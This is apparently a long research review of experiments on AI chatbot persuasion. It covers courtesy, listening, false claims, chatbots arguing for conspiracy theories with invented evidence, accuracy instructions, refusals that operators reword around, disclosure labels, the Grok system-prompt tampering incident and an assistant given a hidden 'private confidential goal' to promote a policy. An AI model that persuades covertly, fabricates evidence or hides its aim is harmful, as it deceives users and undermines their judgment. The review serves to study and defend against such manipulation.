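| Rapport and affirmation | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Questions about the person | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Persuasive effect | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |

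With the information prompt, GPT-5 was the least argumentative of the eight combinations but still one of the least persuasive, so avoiding rebuttals was not enough. It also asked fewer questions and showed less warmth with this prompt, which may partly explain why the prompt worked so badly for it. Claude's rapport score fell much less, from 3.4 to 3.2, and its persuasive effect rose. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes in manner from those of the other differences between the two prompts.

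### Listening before arguing

The British study by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to a randomized test of listening. Its deep canvassing prompt told chatbots to draw out people's views before arguing, and chatbots given this prompt were less persuasive than those given the basic prompt.

Human canvassers have had more success with the technique. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite four field experiments by Broockman and Kalla: *Durably reducing transphobia*, from 2016, and three later ones on reducing exclusionary attitudes through conversation.

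Part of the explanation may be that listening takes up messages that another chatbot would use to present evidence, even in a longer conversation. Anyone who left after the required two messages could have answered a few questions and heard hardly any arguments. A human canvasser can also respond to a voter's experiences by sharing their own, which a chatbot would have to invent.

The result therefore applies to a whole method of conversation in a short chat. It does not show that acknowledging someone's concern weakens an argument. A better test of that would keep the number and content of the arguments fixed and vary only how well the persuader listens.

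Listening may help even human persuaders only a little, since those who relied on methods such as listening did no better against the AI than those who relied on facts.

The 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that a chatbot instructed to listen can still persuade people. But no group talked to a chatbot that didn't listen, so the experiments can't show whether listening helped.

### Tone in the election prompts

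In their standard prompt, Lin and colleagues told the model to be respectful, to begin by gently acknowledging the voter's views, and to answer concerns thoughtfully. In the prompt for their Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelics, they asked for conversational, easy language and did not mention respect.

Lin and colleagues did not test the effect of respect, because the prompts that banned facts kept the same respectful tone and gentle opening. The chatbot's persuasive effect in Canada dropped sharply under that ban, so a respectful manner was not enough to preserve most of the effect without facts and reasons. Respect could still have made those facts and reasons more convincing, but testing this would require a comparison with a rude or neutral chatbot that also used them.

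Two other Polish prompts come closer to changing the tone. One gave almost no advice on tone or strategy, but the chatbots used much the same strategies as they did with the standard prompt, though they told fewer stories. This suggests the models were already polite by default, in which case adding "be respectful" to a prompt may change very little.

Another Polish prompt left out information about the voter. Chatbots with this prompt personalized less, used empathetic listening less and built less rapport, but their effect on stated votes did not differ significantly from that of chatbots with the standard prompt. The samples were small, so a moderate benefit of rapport could have gone undetected.

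Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that the chatbots in the American election experiment used politeness and evidence more than any other strategies. How often they were polite doesn't show whether politeness worked. If nearly every conversation is polite, there are too few rude ones for a comparison.

### An assistant that makes messages more polite

The best randomized test of courtesy comes from conversations between people. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun regulation by text in October 2022, pairing people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. In randomly chosen pairs, one person received help from GPT-3.

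On every other turn, the assistant intercepted that person's message and offered three ways to rephrase it. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, one affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate without agreeing with it, and one used more polite language. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or keep the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions, and their partners read the results as ordinary messages.

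The researchers compared the rephrased messages with the originals to check whether the assistant had followed their instructions. Software that detects politeness found more positive emotion, agreement, acknowledgement and hedging in the rephrased messages. The mix of topics did not change, so the assistant had altered the tone without steering the conversation to other subjects. This check is useful because models sometimes ignore instructions about style. But it averages over ordinary exchanges, so it doesn't show whether a model passes the harder test of staying courteous with someone who keeps insulting it.

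When the assistant had offered at least one suggestion, the user's conversation partner rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did. This measure covered whether raters felt heard, understood and respected. Partners' "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect opponents and consider their views, rose by about 2.5 points, and by about 6 points in conversations that reached four suggestions. Users did not report better conversations, but they too became more willing to hear the other side.

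Participants' views on gun regulation changed no more in the AI-assisted conversations than in the unassisted ones. The researchers had predicted this and found it reassuring, because it suggests that AI can improve a political discussion without pushing people towards a position.

Argyle and colleagues changed the tone of messages but not their position, and found no extra persuasion. This is useful but limited evidence about how to prompt a chatbot to persuade. Two members of the public discussing guns may have few strong arguments that politeness could make more persuasive. A chatbot that can supply plenty of relevant evidence might benefit more from being polite. The assistant also changed only some of one person's messages, and fewer than half of the participants had conversations of the intended length.

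Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect on any of their measures. If courtesy makes people more open to opponents, one polite conversation does not seem enough to keep them that way.

### Hostility towards the other party

People can come to dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other one. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could narrow this gap.

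In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, explained their position, and discussed it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The researchers told the chatbot to stay civil, and randomly assigned whether it presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed with the participant. The table compares three other versions with a chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with them.

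| Chatbot's party and position | Change in the warmth gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | Cooler feelings towards own party |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand, so the largest change was a reduction of about 11%. The researchers argue that conversations work best when they break the expected link between party and opinion. A Democrat would be surprised, for example, to meet a Republican who shares their view on tariffs or a Democrat who rejects it.

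The last row does not fit that explanation, because people expect members of the other party to disagree with them. Kim and colleagues suspect that the civility instruction produced part of this effect. The effect disappeared when they looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Some people may have mistaken polite disagreement for agreement. If so, any chatbot that softens its disagreement enough may leave people unsure what it is arguing for.

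This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not vary civility. The comparison is also weaker because it includes only people who understood the chatbot, and the conversation affected who understood it.

As in the gun experiment, participants' own positions did not shift substantially in any group. The reductions in hostility had also faded by a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, which 82% of participants completed. Participants found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so a company that tuned its chatbot to please users might avoid the conversations that made people less hostile.

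### The same prompt in different voices

Unlike text, a voice conveys tone through pitch and speed. It also leads listeners to make assumptions about the speaker. Researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University isolated one of these assumptions by varying whether an AI caller sounded male or female.

About 4,300 Americans took part in the study, according to *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from Brigham Young University. The Russian newspaper Век gives further details of the study, which appeared in *PNAS*, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) ("Experiment with AI calls"). Participants received a two- to three-minute phone call about either defence spending or government help for the poor. GPT-4o, using one of 14 synthetic voices, asked for their position and then argued for the opposite one. The researchers had told people beforehand that they would deal with an AI, though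 the caller did not introduce itself as one.

The calls moved opinions towards the AI's side on average, and more so on defence than on help for the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall, though female voices did worse in some cases when arguing for positions people associate with men. The university summary calls these penalties "important", while Век describes the drop as small and says it came from an exploratory analysis of subgroups. Until another experiment replicates the drop, the lack of an overall difference is the safer finding.

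The experiment used the same prompt for every voice, which kept the AI's instructions constant. That is hard to do with human callers. The conversations could still differ, because people may answer a man and a woman differently and the model responds to what they say. The experiment did not vary courtesy, but its method would suit a study of courtesy well, since a researcher could give the same arguments to a warm voice and a cold one.

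### Does respect protect people or lower their guard?

One view is that telling a persuasive chatbot to be respectful is a modest safeguard, because it leaves people better able to judge the chatbot's case. People who have room to explain their objections can see whether the chatbot answers them, and when it admits uncertainty, they can better tell how much weight an argument deserves. The gun experiment offers some support, because politer messages made people more willing to listen to opponents without changing their views on guns.

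The opposing view is that courtesy makes people less careful. People often resist when they feel that someone is trying to take away their freedom to hold an opinion, which psychologists call reactance. A gentle manner may prevent this. In their list of strategies, Lin and colleagues write that politeness "reduces defensiveness" by making people feel safe to exchange ideas. That is good in an honest discussion, but defensiveness may be a person's only protection when a chatbot has instructions to argue one side and hide its aim.

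*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, told to choose its own "arguments, tone, and style to maximize persuasiveness", tried to correct misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased. A one-sided chatbot might regain some of that influence if its tone makes it seem even-handed, which is some reason for concern, although the experiment did not test this.

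Both views could be right about different instructions. Admitting uncertainty gives people information they can use against the chatbot's argument, whereas sympathy and affirmation don't show whether the argument is sound. Warmth helps people if it gets them to read a good argument they would otherwise have ignored, but if it gets them to accept a bad one, it works by weakening their judgment, which comes close to manipulation.

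An experiment could tell these apart by varying courtesy and the quality of the arguments independently. Four groups would meet a courteous or a blunt chatbot that used either strong or weak arguments. The useful quantity is

> (courteous − blunt, strong arguments) − (courteous − blunt, weak arguments)

Suppose courtesy raises the effect of strong arguments from 8 to 10 points on a 0–100 scale and leaves the effect of weak ones at 4. The difference between the two gains is +2, which would suggest that courtesy helps people consider good reasons. If courtesy also raised the effect of weak arguments from 4 to 7, the difference would be −1, meaning that courtesy helped weak arguments more than strong ones.

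A difference between differences needs a large sample. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the first and last answers, about 18 points of unexplained variation remain. With n people in each group, the standard error is

> √(4 × 18² / n) = 36 / √n

With 2,500 people per group, the standard error would be 0.72 points, so the experiment would usually detect a difference of 2 points. The experiment would need 10,000 people in total, fewer than Chen and colleagues recruited for their first experiment on the minimum wage and tuition.

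## False claims, concealment and safeguards

A model can produce falsehoods even when its system prompt asks only for good evidence. If told to persuade someone, it may invent a statistic when it runs out of real ones, or frighten the person when calmer arguments fail. Operators can also instruct a chatbot to hide its purpose, as the information prompt does. Researchers have measured how often these things happen and tested several ways to prevent them.

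### Manipulation that nobody asked for

The most direct evidence comes from the Google DeepMind experiments, in which Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and either asked it to use manipulative techniques or forbade it to deceive. A second language model then checked the replies in the public policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other groups, false promises and false urgency.

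It found at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it did not. The conversations lasted at least five rounds. If every reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a manipulative technique, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

> 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37%

Manipulative replies probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real figure is likely lower. The automated judge may also have counted some fair warnings about real dangers as appeals to fear. Even so, forbidding deception did not eliminate manipulation.

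In conversations about public policy, asking the model to manipulate people did not significantly change its effect on any of the four measures of belief and behaviour. With or without that request, it moved people more than one-sided information cards did on three of the four. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, and maligning other groups with larger ones. These correlations are hard to interpret because a chatbot may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade.

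### Accuracy under the most persuasive settings

False claims are easier to measure than manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the claims from their British experiments from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Professional fact-checkers scored a sample of the same claims, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

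The settings that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

| Change to the chatbot | Share of accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62%, against 78% with other prompts | Higher |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5, second study | 56%, against 70% | Higher |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5, third study | 72%, against 82% | Higher |
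| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 12.5 pp lower | 3.5 pp higher |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.2 pp lower | 2.3 pp higher |
| Imitation training of open models | 4.9 pp higher | No clear change |

The information prompt produces more errors, possibly because it asks for specific studies and findings the person is unlikely to know, as well as for facts in general. A model that has already used the well-known evidence may have to use obscure facts, which it is more likely to get wrong, or make something up. This explanation is plausible but untested.

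The information prompt also increased the number of claims, both true and false. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. At the accuracy rates in the table, 25 claims would include about 16 true and 9 or 10 false ones, while 10 claims would include about 8 true and 2 false ones. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, or about seven false claims per conversation instead of one.

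Bigger or newer models were not always more accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, accuracy rose with size. But more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second study were inaccurate, about the same as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

### Does falsehood itself persuade?

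False claims may be why some chatbots persuade so well, or they may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

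Both results suggest that false claims are a by-product, but the fabrication test is weak because the instruction added only two or three false claims in every hundred, too few to show much about their effect. The issues were also ordinary policy questions, on which either side has plenty of true evidence. False claims might matter more to someone defending a false position.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

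Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such positions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then talked with a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the system prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. A separate check classed 91% of the theories as false.

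The table shows how many points belief moved. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly would not argue for the theories. A claim counts as false here if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, a stricter cut-off than the British study's.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
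| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o backed the theory with invented evidence. The experiments had no control group, but in similar earlier studies, people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

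Although the average effects were similar, the debunking chatbot in the first experiment moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while the misleading one moved only 7% that far. People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok raised that share by less than 9 points when they argued for the theory, and those increases may be due to chance.

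Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive here either. Claude moved belief furthest towards the theories, though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the British results.

A person's impression of a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it is misleading them, since participants rated the misleading chatbot no worse than the debunking one. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who had talked to the misleading chatbot, compared with 0.37 points among those who had talked to the debunking one. That gap is very small, at 0.09 SD, and a gap of the same size in the second experiment was not quite statistically significant. The differences were larger when people rated the conversation itself. They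 thought the misleading chatbot made stronger arguments and gave them more new information, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Costello and colleagues suggest that it felt less adversarial because it affirmed a theory people already found partly credible.

After the first experiment, a second chatbot corrected the false claims for the people who had heard them, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The belief of the participant with the chemtrails theory ended at 10%. But this correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. People who talk to a deceptive chatbot outside an experiment are unlikely to get a similar correction.

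### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a simple safeguard. They changed GPT-4o's system prompt so that it no longer permitted the model to invent evidence and required it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The model's effect when arguing for a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking hardly changed.

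The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o had orders to support the theory, it did not try to, and it often ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. If x is the average effect in the remaining conversations, then

> 0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55, so x ≈ 7.8

About 4 points of the 7-point drop came from weaker arguments, and about 3 came from conversations in which the model did not make the case at all.

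The remaining effect shows that the safeguard is limited, because true statements can also mislead, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a chatbot could accurately describe government cloud-seeding programmes and let the reader connect them with the trails behind airliners. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of its conversations where its claims were most accurate.

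An accuracy instruction would probably weaken persuasion less in ordinary politics than in arguments for conspiracy theories. Someone arguing against a higher minimum wage can cite real studies, as can someone debunking a conspiracy theory, and debunking remained almost as persuasive under the instruction. Reducing false claims would still be worthwhile, but the chatbot would remain just as one-sided. An operator who wants to deceive people can also leave the instruction out, so the developer would have to supply it for it to offer much protection.

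### Refusals and developers' rules

GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a developer can build in this kind of protection. When a prompt told it to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, although the prompt was meant to increase it.

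The other models in that experiment complied far more often: Claude Opus 4.6 in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. Standard GPT-4o also complied in 97%, the same rate as the version without safeguards. Refusals therefore depended on the model, and GPT-4o's older safeguards had no visible effect on compliance.

Models almost never refuse to argue about ordinary political questions. Chen and colleagues recorded a single refusal in their two experiments on the minimum wage and college tuition, and GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.2, argued as instructed. This makes sense, because arguing for or against a minimum wage is a normal part of politics, and a debating student may have good reason to ask for such arguments. A one-sided selection of true claims contains no specific falsehood for a model to reject, so refusals offer the least protection on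 the questions that decide most elections.

Refusals can also depend on small changes in wording. Before their 2026 experiment on notices about chatbots, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked whether GPT-5.6 Terra would argue for each of 60 policies. In 5 of 10 trials, it declined to support a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", sometimes saying that it could not help campaign for a particular tax policy. When they changed the ending to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", it complied in all 10 trials. Ten trials is a small test, but an operator could run the same one in a few minutes and choose wording that the model accepts.

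Developers also set written rules. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in their model cards and specifications. There is little evidence of how much such rules reduce persuasion. Anthropic's election tests covered influence operations, but arguing for one policy is a different task, and Claude has readily done it when asked.

Rules on political even-handedness mainly concern what a model does when nobody tells it to take a side. In the American study by Aldahoul and colleagues, models without such an instruction had no detectable effect on opinion, so the default may already be fairly harmless in short chats. A rule doesn't affect chatbots that are told to argue for a side unless it also limits what operators can put in a system prompt. Even then, a company's rules can't restrain someone who runs an open model on their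 own computer.

### Hidden purposes and AI labels

Many proposed safeguards would inform people about the chatbot instead of restricting it. The simplest is a label that identifies it as an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label in July 2026 on 1,500 British adults. All of them talked to the same chatbot with the same information prompt, which included an instruction not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

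| Notice shown to participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Label saying that the chatbot is an AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it told them something they already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

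The fuller notice told people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and included the prompt itself. It halved the shift in opinion. Everyone in the experiment already knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so reading its instructions evidently put people more on their guard than knowing who was behind it.

People who saw the fuller notice did not leave the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the others. They reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for the campaign. An operator therefore has a reason to hide the purpose, and a respectful tone may help by making a one-sided chatbot seem fair.

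The experiment cannot show which part of the notice mattered. The notice revealed that the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal, which may have annoyed people more than the goal did. An honest campaign would remove those instructions from its prompt, and might then lose less persuasive power by being open. The notice could also have a larger effect outside an experiment, where people who read it could decline to talk to the chatbot.

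### General warnings about AI

A warning can describe language models in general, without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments, in which 3,208 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy or with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short text explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

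The warning reduced the average change of opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this had no clear effect beyond that of the general warning. Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 0–100 scale, a drop that could be due to chance.

The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because it depends on how the researchers averaged the results. The warning reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who weren't warned. The two averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter isn't the correct figure either. The warning clearly helped, but "by half" may overstate its effect on a typical issue.

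Everyone also read the warning immediately before the chat. People could soon start clicking past a notice that appears every time they open an app, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same concern about their own disclosure.

A bigger problem with warnings is that they can weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive when it seemed biased, even though it was arguing against misconceptions about economics, so a warning about bias could help someone keep a mistaken belief. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so general distrust would make people harder to persuade of true claims as well as false ones.

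This matters less when a chatbot's purpose is disclosed, because people who then discount a one-sided argument are using relevant information that the operator had withheld. A general warning gives them no such information about the chatbot they are using. Ideally, such a warning would make people better at telling accurate claims from false ones, but Orchinik and Rand leave that for future research.

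### What European law requires

European Union law requires the kind of label that had no effect in the British experiment. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. It does not require them to say what the chatbot is meant to achieve.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the same law covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It would be hard to show that moving one voter's opinion on the minimum wage by a few points meets that standard, even if the chatbot used invented statistics.

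The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, come closer to the disclosure that worked. Political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must also explain their main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say these rules do not cover AI chatbots and suggest applying the same logic to them, so that a persuasive chatbot would have to disclose its purpose and instructions as well as the fact that it is an AI. Because a dishonest operator could report a false purpose, they argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

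## Hidden persuasion instructions in everyday chatbot use

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered, then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, it repeatedly brought up the subject in replies to unrelated questions.

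xAI's explanation was that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning without authorization. The new text told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Whoever added it had got around the company's usual review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Grok itself told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, as SpaceDaily reports. Chatbots can be wrong about their own instructions, but here the company confirmed that an instruction existed and denied only that it had approved it. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

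The edit failed as covert persuasion because users noticed it within hours. A company that wanted to influence people quietly would tell its chatbot to raise the subject only when it fit the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested such an instruction in August and September 2026, and it changed opinions very little.

### An assistant with a private goal

The researchers built a chatbot app with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. People who already used another AI could bring a summary of their preferences, so the new assistant would feel familiar.

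For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the app for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They then sorted 3,160 people into blocks of 20 with similar views and habits, and randomly divided each block into three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
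|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Hidden instruction about basic income | Autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | No hidden instruction | Autumn |
| Overt | 632 | No hidden instruction | Basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy as a response to jobs lost to AI.

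In the covert group, the system prompt contained an extra paragraph headed "Private confidential goals". It described the model as a supporter or an opponent of basic income, whichever the participant was not. When a conversation turned to jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the model was instructed to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was to leave the subject alone.

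The researchers struggled to write an instruction that worked equally well for and against basic income. In tests of the first draft, the model raised the policy in 8 of 40 conversations (20%) when supporting it and 2 of 40 (5%) when opposing it. The researchers revised the wording with an automated method, which narrowed the gap to 30% versus 23% in a larger test, but the gap widened again in real use. Before participants saw a reply, a second model screened it, and the app deleted any closing paragraph about basic income that seemed forced.

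### Few openings, even on an easy topic

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had been in at least one conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

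Most other political topics would have offered fewer opportunities for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the app, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

The final survey measured opinions before and after the chat. To estimate the covert effect, the researchers compared the covert group's opinions before the chat with everyone else's, since the control and overt groups had used the same assistant until then. To estimate the overt effect, they compared the overt and control groups' opinions after the chat.

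| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 pp (interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant because the researchers had committed beforehand to test for movement in only one direction. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no sign of a gradual build-up.

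The overt conversation had roughly ten times the effect. Both estimates use the same pool of voters, opinion scale and issue, so differences between samples or questions cannot explain the gap.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning it compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the treatment reached them. This is the right figure for estimating how a hidden instruction would affect a company's users as a whole, but it averages together people who read arguments about basic income and people who never saw any.

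The effect on those who did is called the complier average causal effect. If assignment to the covert group could change opinions only by exposing people to the arguments, then

> intent-to-treat effect = (extra share of people exposed) × (effect on those people)

Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% above because it leaves out conversations where the assistant mentioned basic income without arguing its side. The effect on people reached is therefore

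> 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' own estimate is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

The calculation also assumes that the hidden instruction did not stop anyone from seeing an argument they would otherwise have seen. This is almost certainly true, because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified assistant saw such an argument. The other assumption is slightly less certain, because a neutral mention of basic income might also affect opinion. Dividing by 60% instead of 51% gives 0.057 SD, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this choice.

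If rarity were the whole explanation, the people reached would have moved as far as those in the overt chat, and the effect on the full covert group would have been

> 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

The real effect was less than a fifth of that. Covert persuasion was about a tenth as strong overall because it reached only about half of the group and had about a fifth of the effect on those it reached.

The covert effect must have been weak partly because the arguments were so short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who saw the assistant's arguments saw them in fewer than three conversations on average, so they probably read less about basic income over eight weeks than the overt group read in a few minutes. They also had less reason to object, so the assistant had fewer chances to respond to objections.

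Timing also matters because the survey measured the overt effect immediately, while people might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a suitable opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated covert effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. For openings within seven days, it was 0.087 SD. The researchers caution that the comparison is only suggestive because these groups depend on how people used the app, but it fits the idea that the effect of a passing remark fades quickly.

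The wording of the instruction probably doesn't explain this result. In the side experiment on social media, a hidden instruction clearly moved opinion when the researchers paid people to discuss the topic. That instruction let the chatbot make a much fuller case than one or two sentences would allow, and even so, its effect had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

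Velez and colleagues also looked at whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third was no more persuaded. This result does not rule out an effect of repetition. If the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, it would be about 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

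### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, people in the covert group were more inclined to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.113 SD. These differences are small, roughly an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. By comparison, participants rated the overt chat as more biased than the chat about autumn by 1.28 SD.

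Despite their complaints, the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant just as much. But the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers wouldn't have. It is unclear whether a drop of this size in stated willingness would lead many users to leave a company's product, especially if friends, work files and habit tied them to it.

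Arguing harder would probably annoy users more. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated a reply to each under the overt instruction. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people like, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. When the overt reply mentioned basic income, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations.

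### Limits in both directions

Covert persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be elsewhere. Basic income is an obscure issue, so people's views on it should be easy to change, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics.

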